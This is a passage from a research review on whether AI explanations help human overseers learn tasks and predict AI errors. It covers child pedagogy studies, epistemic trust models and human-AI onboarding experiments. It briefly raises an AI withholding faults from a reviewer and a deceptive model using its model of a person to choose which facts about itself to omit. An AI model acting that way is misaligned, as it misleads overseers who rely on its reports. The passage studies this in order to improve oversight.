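An online version of the task produced a different result. Bass, Colantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Children's sensitivity to automatic behavior relates to pedagogical reasoning*, showed children aged three to seven videos of a teacher demonstrating a virtual toy, either deliberately or by accident. Among the 114 children in the final sample, 17.8% of clicks went to the demonstrated function after deliberate teaching and 20.3% after an accident, the reverse of the prediction. Bass and colleagues concluded that the online version had failed to prompt the usual reasoning about teachers. The effect evidently depends on the setting, which matters for AI explanations because overseers usually see them on a screen.

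Whom the lesson is for also matters. In a second experiment with 64 preschoolers, Bonawitz and colleagues had some children overhear the demonstration instead of receiving it. Those who overheard an adult teaching another child found an average of 0.75 other functions, close to the 0.50 found by children who were taught directly. Those who overheard the same lesson given to a parent found 1.31. The children seem to have assumed that another child knew about as much as they did, so a lesson that was complete for that child would be complete for them too. They may also have paid less attention to the parent's lesson, though they learned the squeak equally well.

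An AI explanation written for a specialist may leave out what any specialist would know. A less expert overseer who assumes it was written for them would take those omissions as a sign that there was nothing more to say.

### Noticing what a teacher left out

Learners can also judge a teacher less helpful for leaving something out. In 2014, Hyowon Gweon, Laura Schulz and colleagues let six- and seven-year-olds explore a toy until they had found everything it did. MIT News' *The whole truth* describes two nearly identical-looking versions of the toy, one with four functions and one with only a wind-up mechanism. The children then watched a puppet teach another puppet about the toy by demonstrating only the wind-up mechanism. When they rated the teacher's helpfulness from 1 to 20, children who knew about the three missing functions gave much lower scores than children whose toy had only the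 wind-up mechanism.

In a second experiment, the teacher then demonstrated one function of a new toy that had four. Children who knew the teacher had left things out of an earlier lesson explored the new toy much more thoroughly than those who had seen a complete lesson. They had learned to treat this teacher's omissions as weaker evidence that there was nothing else to find.

In a similar rating task by Gweon and Asaba (2018), four- and five-year-olds gave a lower rating to the teacher who left things out only if they had first seen one who showed everything, which gave them something to compare the incomplete lesson with. Stanford News (2017) reports that the order did not have this effect on six- and seven-year-olds.

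MIT News reports that in another study, Gweon and Schulz found that children prefer teachers who don't explain what the children already know or could work out. A good teacher therefore leaves a lot out, and the learner has to judge whether an omission is considerate or misleading. The six- and seven-year-olds could judge because they had explored the first toy before the lesson. An overseer who relies on an AI because they can't examine the whole problem often has no such knowledge.

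### Judging knowledge and helpfulness together

The basic model assumes that the teacher is knowledgeable and helpful. Models of *epistemic trust* make the learner work this out while learning about the world. In the version by Shafto, Eaves and colleagues (2012), in *Epistemic trust*, an informant gives a label ℓ for an object, and the learner infers the correct label s, whether the informant is knowledgeable (k), and whether the informant is helpful (h):

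P(s, k, h | ℓ) ∝ P(ℓ | s, k, h) P(s) P(k) P(h)

Here, h now stands for helpfulness instead of a hypothesis. A knowledgeable informant believes the correct label, and an ignorant one believes a label picked at random. A helpful informant tends to choose labels that will lead the learner to share the informant's belief, and an unhelpful one tends to choose labels that won't.

A wrong label could therefore come from ignorance or ill will, and the learner has to judge how likely each is. Suppose there are four possible labels, the learner knows the right one, and they start out 60% sure that the informant is knowledgeable and 60% sure that the informant is helpful. Suppose also, for simplicity, that helpful informants always say what they believe and unhelpful ones always say a different label at random. After one wrong label, the learner should be 44% sure that the informant is knowledgeable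 and 33% sure that the informant is helpful. After one right label, the figures would be 78% and 91%.

Shafto, Eaves and colleagues compared their model with four earlier sets of experiments on four-year-olds. The children preferred informants who had named familiar objects correctly, and the preference was weaker when the informants' records were mixed. They also sided with majorities and switched away from a familiar teacher who made mistakes. When warned that an informant was a "big liar", they tended to pick the cup the informant had not pointed to. The model reproduced all these patterns with a single, moderate expectation that informants are knowledgeable and helpful, while versions that included only informants' knowledge or only their intent did not. In 2017, Eaves and Shafto extended the analysis to a wider range of ages and found clear development in reasoning about intent during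 childhood, but no appreciable change in reasoning about knowledge.

The same approach shows how trust in the teacher affects what the learner infers about the toy. Suppose the learner thinks the teacher is equally likely to be helpful or careless. The helpful teacher shows A alone for one in ten two-function toys, while the careless one shows whichever single function she happens to hit. Seeing A alone should now make the learner 77% sure of "A only", compared with 91% when the teacher is known to be helpful. If the learner then discovers B, the probability that the teacher is helpful falls from 50% to 17%, and the same demonstration on the next toy should make the learner only 70% sure of "A only". Gweon's six- and seven-year-olds did much the same, but this loss of trust depends on the learner finding the missing function.

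An overseer can find some of an AI's omissions by checking cases where they already know the answer. But if the AI gets those cases right, the overseer will also trust it more, and so treat its silence on cases they can't check as stronger evidence that there is nothing to report. This is reasonable in the epistemic trust model, which assumes that an informant is either knowledgeable or not. It is riskier with an AI that is reliable on easy questions and unreliable on hard ones.

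### When the teacher is an AI

Researchers have applied the teacher's half of this theory to AI. Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describe Bayesian Teaching, in which a program uses a model of the user to predict which explanations will lead to a chosen belief about the AI, and favours those. It has been used to pick example images to help people predict what an image classifier will do. Yang and colleagues treat the person as a passive recipient, and the learner models in their examples use the content of an explanation but not the program's reasons for selecting it.

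One of the methods they analyse, called RISE, highlights the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's answer. Its learner model is the classifier itself, which receives the image with some parts covered. A region of an X-ray with no highlight had little effect on the classifier's output. A doctor who read the highlights as if a helpful colleague had chosen them could wrongly conclude that the region had no bearing on the diagnosis.

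The experiments in this section used human teachers, puppets or selections that participants attributed to a person. They show that people can treat what a teacher leaves out as evidence, but not how strongly overseers do so when the teacher is an AI. An overseer might make the full inference if they see the AI as a knowledgeable colleague, but almost none if they see it as a search tool.

If overseers do make this inference, the toy example applies directly to them. Suppose an AI reviews a contract and reports one faulty clause. Before reading the review, the overseer thought the contract was equally likely to have one fault or two. If the overseer trusts the AI to report both faults nine times in ten when there are two, they should now be 91% sure that the rest of the contract is sound. The review looks the same whether the AI found no second fault, missed it or withheld it, so the overseer's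 confidence rises equally in all three cases. More detail about the first fault could strengthen the inference by making the AI seem more knowledgeable, without providing any evidence about the other clauses.

The interrupted lesson suggests a possible remedy. Children kept exploring when they had another explanation for why the teacher had stopped. Similarly, an overseer who is told that the AI checked only the payment clauses, or had room to list only one fault, would have a reason not to assume that everything else is fine.

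## Do machine-made lessons leave people better at the task?

An overseer who has learned to find faulty contract terms can check the clauses an AI didn't flag, instead of having to trust that they are sound. Several research groups have built AI explanations meant to teach people the task itself. They test these explanations by having people judge new cases without the AI.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, call this use of explanations "knowledge extraction". They cite an experiment by Warren and colleagues in which people learned to make predictions about blood alcohol. People who had trained without explanations later got 59.0% of new cases right. Those who had trained with causal explanations got 61.4%. Those who had trained with counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the outcome, got 63.6%, which was 4.6 percentage points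 more than the group without explanations.

### Practice scores and exam scores

Scores can be very different while people still have the help. *Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. Some practised with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints, written with teachers' help, instead of full answers, and some without AI. The ordinary version raised practice grades by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%.

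The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had used the ordinary version scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, though they didn't think they had learned less. Those who had used the tutoring version scored about the same as students who had never had AI. Someone judging only by the practice grades would have concluded that both versions helped students learn mathematics, and that the tutoring version helped a great deal.

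### Choosing examples for real learners

The simplest machine-made lesson is a well-chosen series of examples with the right answers. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues (2014), in *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, designed such lessons for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Their model learner holds one rule at a time and keeps it until an example contradicts it. She then jumps to another rule at random, favouring those that have fitted the earlier examples. Each time a rule gets an example wrong, its weight in that choice is multiplied by

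1 / (1 + e^(αm))

Here m is how confidently the rule was wrong, and α is how heavily the learner penalizes mistakes. If α is infinite, she drops any rule that makes a mistake, as classical teaching theory assumes. The researchers set α to 2, so a rule that is wrong with m = 1 keeps 12% of its weight, while one that is wrong with m = 0.1 keeps 45%. Borderline examples therefore do little to make the learner doubt false rules. The researchers' program, STRICT, starts with easy examples and moves on to harder ones, whereas a program that assumes learners drop a rule after one mistake starts with hard ones.

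The program also needs a list of the false rules people might hold. To get one for telling butterflies from moths, the researchers had 60 workers label 160 images and used software to infer the rule behind each worker's answers. They then taught other workers and tested them on new images without feedback.

In all, 1,600 workers took part in three tasks, which involved invented insects, butterflies and moths, and woodpeckers. In every task, workers taught by STRICT did significantly better than untaught workers. STRICT's advantage over other lessons of the same length is less certain. When it was compared with random examples, the p-value was 0.05 for the insects and 0.07 for the woodpeckers. These tests compared the average scores of whole groups, so each used only a few pairs of numbers. The experiment is good evidence that people learn from examples, but weaker evidence that the method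 of choosing the examples matters.

The choice clearly mattered in another 2014 experiment, reported by Patil, Zhu and colleagues in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*. Their model learner compares each new item with remembered examples of two categories. If the item's total similarity to the first category is A and to the second is B, the model picks the first with probability A^γ / (A^γ + B^γ). A low γ represents someone who can recall only a few examples at once. If a line is 10% more similar to the "long" examples than to the "short" ones, a model with γ at 4.8, a value fitted to earlier human data, calls it long 61% of the time. With γ at 48, which represents a much better memory, it calls the line long 99% of the time.

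The researchers taught 600 online participants to sort lines by length, giving each person one of four sets of 20 examples, and then had them sort 60 lines without feedback. The table shows the model's predicted error rates.

| Examples in the lesson | Predicted errors, limited memory | Predicted errors, very good memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bunched far from the cut-off | 24.5% | 21.6% |
| Spread evenly outward from the cut-off | 26.1% | 21.6% |
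| Random | 33.2% | 26.2% |
| Bunched close to the cut-off | 39.7% | 21.6% |

No learner could get below 21.6% error, because the categories overlapped. People behaved like the learner with limited memory. They did best with the first two sets, whose results did not differ significantly, and worst with examples close to the cut-off, which taught them less than random ones. When they saw the two lines nearest the cut-off together, 97% could tell which was longer, so poor eyesight doesn't explain this.

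Examples just either side of a cut-off were the worst lesson for people here, although they are ideal for a learner that works by elimination. To teach an overseer that an AI fails on contracts longer than 40 pages, a developer might do better to show it succeeding on five-page contracts and failing on 200-page ones, though the overseer would still be unsure about contracts near 40 pages.

### Showing learners where to look

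STRICT shows learners the right answer but not what in the image makes it right. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, highlighted the parts of each image that a neural network had used to recognise the correct category. Their program, EXPLAIN, uses the same model of the learner as STRICT, but also favours images that are typical of their category and images whose highlights are compact and easy to read.

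Learners saw 20 images with feedback and then classified 20 new ones without feedback or highlights. About 40 online workers took each version of each lesson. The table shows their average accuracy on the new images.

| Task | Random images | Random images with highlights | Images chosen by STRICT | Images chosen by EXPLAIN, with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five butterfly species | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
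| Eye scans, three diagnoses | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| Three Chinese characters | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |

The first two columns show the effect of the highlights alone, because the images were random in both. Highlights added 2 points for butterflies and 12 for each of the other tasks. If individual scores vary by about 20 points, which is a guess, a trial with 40 people per group has a good chance of detecting only a gain of at least 12 or 13 points. By that standard, the gains for eye scans and Chinese characters are probably real, while the gain for butterflies could easily be chance. A trial of this size would also usually miss a gain as small as the one in the blood alcohol experiment.

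EXPLAIN did badly on the Chinese characters. Its fourth image was an unusual handwritten version that most learners got wrong, and they later did worse on that character in the test. The program had used features from a neural network to measure how similar the images were. When the researchers instead used similarity judgments from 51 people, and scored the clarity of the highlights by hand, new learners reached 65%. The researchers made these changes after seeing the failure, so the result needs repeating, but it suggests that the first version was poor at predicting which images people find similar.

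Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets*, split the learner's job into two steps, deciding which features to look at and deciding what they mean. An explanation teaches the first step directly. They proved that for some tasks, the best lesson without explanations is arbitrarily worse than the best lesson with them. In tests with simulated learners, their program, NOTES, also beat every alternative.

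The gains were smaller with people than in simulation. In five tasks, with about 30 people per method, learners saw 5 to 12 images with arrows pointing to important features and then classified 12 new images. NOTES came first or second of three methods on each task, which is weak support for a method that always came first in simulation. In one task, learners struggled to see the small differences in size they were supposed to use.

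In both experiments, the highlights and arrows supported correct labels, so neither experiment shows what people would learn from an AI that sometimes explained a wrong answer.

### Ultra-strong machine learning

In 1988, the AI pioneer Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning. A *weak* system gets better with data. A *strong* system also expresses what it has learned in a form people can read. An *ultra-strong* system teaches it to people, who then perform better than they would have by studying the data alone. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, express the last standard as a difference:

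explanatory effect = accuracy after examples and explanations − accuracy after examples alone

People take the test without the explanations. A statistically reliable positive effect meets Michie's standard, and a negative effect means the explanations did harm.

Their experiment used a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players win by capturing three territories on one island or three that share a resource. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned these into words and pictures. The two-move rule is to make two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. The three-move rule is to make one threat, let the opponent block it, and then find a move that makes two.

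The researchers analysed 58 of the 90 online participants, 29 in each group, chosen because their starting scores were average. For one-move wins, the explanations made no difference. For two-move wins, people who had seen explanations did better than those who had studied only examples (p = 0.028). For three-move wins, people's performance fell after they saw the explanations (p = 0.005). A standard correction for testing three levels of difficulty would leave only the drop on three-move wins statistically significant.

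Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with a "cognitive window". An explanation does harm if the rule is too complex to take in, because people apply a half-learned version of it. It helps only if applying the rule takes less mental effort than solving the problem without it. People can spot a win in one move without a rule. In the two-move case, counting threats saves them from having to look ahead. The three-move rule has seven parts, and online participants who described their strategies rarely mentioned more than two. But the researchers estimated the limit on complexity from answers in the same experiment, so they have not tested it independently.

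In a later experiment, the order of the lessons mattered more than the explanations. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2022) asked people to sort fruit by weight using only a balance. Some first learned to merge two sorted rows into one, a step in an efficient sorting method, while others first learned to sort. Half of each group also received explanations of merging. Among the 79 people analysed, those who had learned merging first did better on the final sorting test (p = 0.001). Explanations had no significant effect on either task. The researchers had expected no benefit for merging, because the explained rule was no easier to apply than the obvious method. With only about 40 people with explanations and 40 without, the experiment could also have missed a modest gain in sorting.

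### Lessons written by language models

In these experiments, the researchers worded the explanations themselves, which takes expert work for every new subject. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, tested whether large language models (LLMs) could do this instead. Participants had to find a faulty connection in an electrical circuit. A good first test rules out about half of the possible locations, whatever the result. Participants learned this strategy on circuits and then also had to apply it to blocked water pipes and to searching an ordered list.

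Of the 144 people analysed, 40 learned from examples and feedback alone, 62 also received explanations written by LLMs, and 42 received short explanations written by experts. The groups did not differ significantly on any of the three tasks. In an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who had started well, those with expert explanations did better on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers looked at several such subgroups, so this result is tentative and needs follow-up. The experts' explanations were also much shorter than the LLMs', so the result doesn't show that experts teach better in general.

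LLM judges had rated the machine-written explanations higher than hand-made templates like those in the earlier experiments. For one part of the lesson, they had also given high scores to explanations that ignored the circuit's structure, a serious mistake that the researchers had to screen out. A developer who relied on these judges to choose training material for overseers could have picked a long, well-organised lesson that was wrong.

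DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both from early 2025, wrote the explanations, and newer models may teach better. Better writing alone might not fix the judging, though, because the criteria rewarded depth and detail without penalising explanations that take more effort to read. An alternative is to have LLMs take the test in the learners' place. When Kenny and colleagues tried this with 14 models on five uses of explanations, the models' rankings of explanations tended to agree with those from human experiments. The team recommends using this method to supplement tests on people.

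So far, the clearest gains after the help was withdrawn have come from highlighting visible features, showing examples far from the cut-off, and teaching simple steps before complex ones. The evidence is thin. Apart from the experiment on line lengths, most of these comparisons had 20 to 60 people per group. The online participants also took the test in the same session as the lesson, so nobody knows how much they would have remembered a week later.

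### Learning from an AI that knows more

Overseers may eventually need to learn things that no human teacher knows. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is far stronger than any person. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted new chess concepts from it and used example positions to teach them to four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving positions that illustrated the concepts. The study shows that humans can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but four players are too few to show how much or how easily. Chess players can also test new ideas independently, because unsound ideas lose games. An overseer who learned a new way to read contracts from an AI might have no comparable test.

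Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose turning such lessons into conversations in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*. In *agentic interpretability*, an AI builds a model of what a person knows and misunderstands, and uses it to help that person understand the AI. The AI should offer help without waiting for the right question. In their chess example, an AI could notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positional play, and set puzzles just beyond the player's ability. This would address a weakness of the fixed lessons above, which relied on a model of the learner chosen in advance.

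The paper proposes an idea but doesn't report an experiment. The idea would be hard to test because each conversation would depend on the person's replies, so no two people would get the same lesson. Kim and colleagues suggest using LLMs as stand-ins for people where appropriate, but they still want to measure whether the conversations help people with real tasks, such as fixing a model faster.

Kim and colleagues also warn that the method depends on a cooperative AI. A deceptive model could leave out important facts about its own behaviour, and detailed knowledge of what the person knows might help it choose which ones. For high-stakes safety work, they think methods that directly inspect a model's internal workings may be more suitable. They also suggest combining the two approaches. Researchers could question a model while altering parts of its internals, and check its explanations against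 the changes they observe.

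## Can people be taught to predict when an AI will be wrong?

Developers can also use records of an AI's past answers to teach overseers where it tends to fail, but most people start with an assumption about the AI that makes this harder to learn.

### People expect the AI to see what they see

Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, asked people to predict how an AI would label photographs. For a photograph of a barn with a weathervane, the options were "barn" and "flagpole", and the AI had chosen "flagpole". People who can see a barn tend to predict "barn". Assuming that the AI will judge as you do is called *belief projection*, and it was strongest for the categories people knew best.

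The explanations came from Bayesian Teaching, which picks examples by simulating their effect on the user. For each photograph, a program drew two example images from each of the two categories. It tried them out on a stand-in for the user, a model that labels a photograph by comparing it with the examples. Each set of four images received a score:

score = f(d | τ₁) / [f(d | τ₁) + f(d | τ₂)]

Here d is the photograph, τ₁ is the pair of images from the category the AI chose, τ₂ is the pair from the other category, and f measures how well the photograph fits a pair. The score is the probability that the stand-in will agree with the AI. If the barn photograph fits the flagpole images four times as well as the barn images, the score is 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. The program counted any set above 0.8 as helpful. Examples are chosen to lead the stand-in to the AI's decision, whether or not that decision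 is right, so the best examples here make this barn look like a flagpole. The full explanation also highlighted the parts of each image that most influenced the AI's decision.

Participants predicted the AI's labels for 150 photographs, 100 of which the AI had mislabeled. The table compares the 66 people who saw full explanations with the 76 who saw none.

| | No explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
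| Fidelity | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| AI errors predicted | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Right AI answers predicted | 85.3% | 78.9% |

With the explanations, people correctly predicted about 11 more of the AI's 100 errors but 3 fewer of its 50 right answers. Few AI systems in use are wrong two times out of three. If the same rates held for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, explanations would lower fidelity from 80% to 75%, because there would be many more right answers to mispredict. The gain and the loss would cancel out for an AI that is wrong 36% of the time.

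An overseer might still accept this trade-off if missing an error is worse than making five or six needless checks. Out of 100 answers from the AI that is wrong 10% of the time, they would suspect about one more of the 10 errors and about six more of the 90 right answers.

The trade looks less like skill once discrimination (d′) and willingness to accept (the criterion) are separated. If predicting a right answer counts as accepting it, the group averages give a d′ of 0.60 without explanations and 0.65 with them, while the criterion rises from −0.75 to −0.48, so the explanations mainly made people more suspicious. Highlights had a similar effect across the whole experiment, cutting the odds that people would expect a right answer by 35% when the AI was wrong and by 43% when it was right. Telling people that the AI had got most of these photographs wrong might have worked just as well, but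 no group received that information.

By contrast, helpful examples made people better at predicting the AI's right answers than random examples did, but no better at predicting its errors. The stand-in's score likewise predicted people's success only when the AI was right. This is probably because the stand-in used the same neural network as the AI, so it was easier to lead into the AI's mistakes than people, who could see the barn.

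### Examples of when to rely on the AI

Overseers often have to decide which questions to leave to the AI before they see its answers. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2022), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, designed lessons for this decision. They model the learner as someone who recalls any lesson examples similar enough to a new question and follows what those examples taught her, either relying on the AI or answering herself. If no example is similar enough, she decides as she did before the lessons.

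Each example therefore covers a region of similar questions, and the teacher picks both the example and the size of its region. At each step, a greedy program adds the example and region that would prevent the most additional mistakes. If the same choice is best throughout each region, the resulting lesson reduces mistakes by at least 63% as much as the best possible lesson of the same length.

People then worked through each example in four steps. They answered the question, then found out whether they and the AI had been right. Next, they saw two questions, one just inside the region and one just outside it, along with ten words typical of the region. Finally, they wrote a rule in their own words, such as "AI is bad at chemistry and flowers".

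In the experiment, 150 online workers answered questions about passages from Wikipedia. The simulated AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. Fifty workers took this lesson, which had nine examples. Another 50 took a lesson built with LIME, a standard method for finding influential words. Both groups had their own notes during the test, but had to choose whether to use the AI's answer without seeing it. The last 50 had no lesson but could see the AI's answers. Scores, out of 100, measure how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

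| Group | Overall | When they answered themselves | When they used the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taught | 58.2 | 67.6 | 50.7 |
| Taught with LIME | 52.9 | 56.9 | 48.1 |
| Untaught, AI's answer visible | 57.6 | 57.6 | 57.8 |
| Taught, wrote accurate rules (25 people) | 62.8 | 73.9 | 53.4 |
| Taught, wrote inaccurate rules (25 people) | 53.5 | 60.6 | 50.0 |

Half of the taught workers identified where the AI failed, compared with 14 of the 50 in the LIME group. The taught workers who did scored nine points higher than those who didn't, though part of that gap may be because careful workers both write better rules and answer more questions correctly.

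Knowing the rules did not ensure that people followed them. The AI answered 7 of the 15 test questions correctly (46.7%), so workers who chose at random when to use it would have been right about as often on the questions where they used it. Workers with accurate rules were right only 53.4% of the time when they used it, with a margin of error of almost seven points. They did much better on the questions they answered themselves.

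### Rules in plain language

Since half of the workers had written poor rules, a follow-up project had a language model write the rules instead. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) first recorded when people relied on an AI and when they should have. A program then found regions of the data where people's reliance habits made them less accurate, and a language model described each region.

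The language model's first description of a region is often too broad. One region consisted of pictures of empty highways at night, but the first description did not mention that the roads were empty. The program searched for pictures outside the region that matched the description, and found a busy city street at night. It also searched for pictures inside the region that matched the description poorly. Given these counterexamples, the language model revised its description to an "uncongested highway during the night".

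The lessons, which the researchers call *onboarding*, improved people's accuracy on one of two tasks, finding traffic lights in blurred photographs. People were right 78.5% of the time alone and 77.2% with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. After onboarding, people with the AI reached 82.6% (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). A simpler lesson, using regions from another method, brought people to 80.4%. With about 50 people per group, the 2.2-point gap between the two lessons could easily be due to chance.

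The second task used exam questions from MMLU, a standard test of language models, with GPT-3.5 as the AI. People using the AI scored 75.0% without onboarding lessons and 74.4% after them. A third group received no lessons but saw the matching rule beside each question as a recommendation. They scored 69.8%, although that drop was not significant after correction.

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why onboarding had failed on MMLU. They found that GPT-3.5 did have weak subjects worth teaching, so the more likely cause was poor descriptions of those weaknesses. On a scale where 5 is a perfect match with a known weakness, the 2023 method's descriptions never averaged more than 3.25. When GPT-4o was given the wrong answers and asked what they had in common, its descriptions often scored closer to 4.

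They also questioned whether accuracy was the right measure of success. Someone may correctly decide not to trust the AI on a law question and still get the answer wrong because they don't know any law. Their accuracy wouldn't reflect what they had learned, but the same lesson would help an overseer who can pass the question to a lawyer.

Stringham and colleagues therefore asked 20 people to judge whether they should use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them the rules from the 2023 project, and asked again. Eighteen of them improved, and the average gain was large (0.88 standard deviations). The questions were the same both times and there was no untaught comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. In a pilot with six online workers, the researchers had been confident in only two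 workers' understanding of the task.

With the rules, people's accuracy at anticipating failures rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied rules to questions that the rules did not clearly fit. An overseer who has a list of an AI's weaknesses therefore still needs to recognise each weakness when it comes up.

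### Warnings beside the answer

One solution is to show the warning only on the cases it concerns. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this on fake hotel reviews, satellite images and birds in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Each participant judged 30 items with a mock AI. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items but only 3 of the 10 items from two groups it often got wrong, such as reviews with many exclamation marks. Some participants saw a note on each of those 10 items that gave the AI's accuracy for that kind of item.

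With about 25 people per group, the notes produced no significant gain in overall accuracy over the AI alone on any task. But people with the AI and the notes were more accurate than people with no AI on the review and bird tasks. On satellite images, nothing improved on the accuracy of about 90% that people already reached alone.

The notes clearly improved judgments in only one group of weak items, two similar kinds of woodpecker. The AI's wrong answers had made people worse at telling the birds apart than they were alone, and the notes restored their accuracy. For the reviews, the notes made no significant difference on weak items, though people could have used them to decide when to reverse the AI's answers. If an AI is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the opposite answer is right 80% of the time. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people didn't know whether to override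 the AI even when they knew it was probably wrong.

People also tended to rely on the AI more when an item had no note, much as learners draw conclusions from what a teacher leaves unsaid. This helped them here because the AI was 95% accurate on those items and the list of weak groups was complete. If the developer had found only one of the two weak groups, the absence of notes would have encouraged people to rely on the AI just as much for the other.

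Warnings may also help people who control a changing system, as Rieger, Schindler and colleagues (2025) report in *Explaining AI weaknesses improves human–AI performance in a dynamic control task*.

### How people read highlighted features

All these lessons rely on assumptions about how people use what they see. *CoAX* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested such assumptions directly by asking 20 students to think aloud while predicting an AI's answers from tables of five features, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. Some explanations had bars showing how much each feature mattered, and others also showed which answer each feature favoured.

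When the bars showed each feature's direction, all the students roughly added up the evidence on each side. When the bars showed only importance, the students' strategies varied. Some looked at the most important features and recalled wines with similar values. Others guessed each feature's direction and then added up the evidence. A few looked for patterns in the bars and ignored the wine's actual values, which cannot work reliably because a feature's importance depends on its value. Some stopped using the explanation and went back to watching a few favourite features.

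The researchers turned each strategy into a program with a limited memory. In it, an example's influence depends on how similar it is to the new case and how long ago the person saw it:

influence = e^(−αd) / √t

The distance d measures how different the two cases are, α sets how quickly influence fades with that difference, and t is the time since the person saw the example. If two examples are equally similar but one was seen four times as long ago, it has half the influence of the other. The program drops the oldest examples altogether.

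They then fitted the programs to the choices of 335 online participants. With directional bars on the screen, adding up was the best fit for everyone whose choices did not look random. After the bars were removed, only 32% to 65% kept using that strategy, depending on the dataset, and the rest relied on a few favourite features. With importance bars, the best fit for 22% to 35% was a strategy that ignored the explanation. About 14% of all participants seemed to be guessing.

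CoAX was a better learner model than general-purpose machine learning, but not on every measure. For people shown directional bars, it assigned a typical probability of 73% to the choices they actually made, compared with 65% for the best alternative, a small neural network. But CoAX has more adjustable settings, and the network scored better for this group on a measure that penalises them. For the other two groups, CoAX scored slightly better on that measure too.

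The task was to predict the AI's answer, not its errors. People could nearly read that answer off the screen by adding up the directional bars, which takes no knowledge of wine or of the AI's weaknesses. In simulations by Rawshan and colleagues, learners with directional bars did equally well with any number of training examples from 1 to 13. So when people predict the AI accurately with an explanation in view, the explanation may be giving away the answer. The more informative result is that, when tested without bars, people who had trained with either kind generally predicted the AI better than people who had never seen any.

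### When the learner model is wrong

Mozannar and colleagues (2022) used simulations to show how much less learners gain from a lesson on when to rely on an AI if the teacher misjudges them. They taught each artificial learner with 30 examples, then measured how far its accuracy fell below that of someone who always knew whether to rely on the AI.

| What the teacher got wrong | Shortfall after the lesson |
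|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.4 points |
| When the learner already relies on the AI | 6.9 points |
| How far the learner generalises from each example | 9.7 points |
| Where the learner makes mistakes without the AI | 13.5 points |
| All three | 15.1 points |

Learners with no lesson fell short by 16.7 points, so getting everything wrong removed most of the lesson's benefit. The most harmful single error was misjudging the learner's own ability. To advise someone on when to rely on an AI, the teacher has to know where that person would do worse than the AI. If the AI is right 70% of the time on a topic, an overseer who is right 50% of the time should leave that topic to the AI, while one who is right 90% of the time should keep it.

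The teacher may need only a rough idea of the learner's ability. In the simulations, it could misjudge the learner's error rate on a topic by up to 25 percentage points with no noticeable loss. But in the experiment with the 150 workers, the program chose examples without information about the workers' abilities or habits, which may be one reason the lesson did so little for the group as a whole. The 2023 project measured both abilities and habits before teaching anyone, using 25 people for the traffic-light task.

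That approach still treats overseers as one average person. CoAX suggests that people looking at the same importance bars follow at least four different strategies, so a lesson that suits one person may mislead another. Developers could choose a display that most people read the same way, such as the directional bars, or test each overseer and adapt the lesson.

### New versions and errors without a pattern

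Even a good lesson about an AI's errors goes out of date when the AI changes. Using school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues looked for skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. They found five for GPT-3.5 and one for the newer GPT-4o. An overseer who had learned to expect errors on all five skills and then switched to GPT-4o would have needed to drop at least four of those rules. Cabrera and colleagues cite research by Gagan Bansal and others in which updates caused new failures because the AI no longer behaved as its users expected. Cabrera's group recommends issuing new descriptions with each new version. Each update would then require new tests and descriptions, and overseers would need time to learn the new rules and unlearn the old ones.

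Other errors may follow no rule that a person could state. The 2022 experiment used a simulated AI partly because a leading model for the same questions had only a few small regions of error, which would have made workers' rules hard to check. Cabrera and colleagues also used a simulated AI, and its failures fell into neat groups. People would probably learn less about a system with irregular failures than they did about the simple patterns in these experiments.

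The best-defined pattern may also cover few of the errors. GPT-4o's one weak skill accounted for 11% of its mistakes on the mathematics problems. Suppose an AI gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them wrong, and a rule flags 11% of the errors, and a third of the answers it flags are wrong. An overseer who followed the rule perfectly would check about 17 answers and find about 6 errors, whereas 17 answers picked at random would contain about one. About 44 errors would remain among the unflagged answers, and to catch those the overseer would have to judge each answer using whatever the AI shows with it.

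## Do explanations shown with an AI's answer raise accuracy or only confidence?

Most AI explanations come with the answer they support, and the overseer sees both before deciding. To measure what the explanation adds, researchers need a comparison group that sees only the answer. A comparison with people who have no AI can't isolate the explanation's effect, because the answer alone often makes people more accurate.

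### An AI no better than its users

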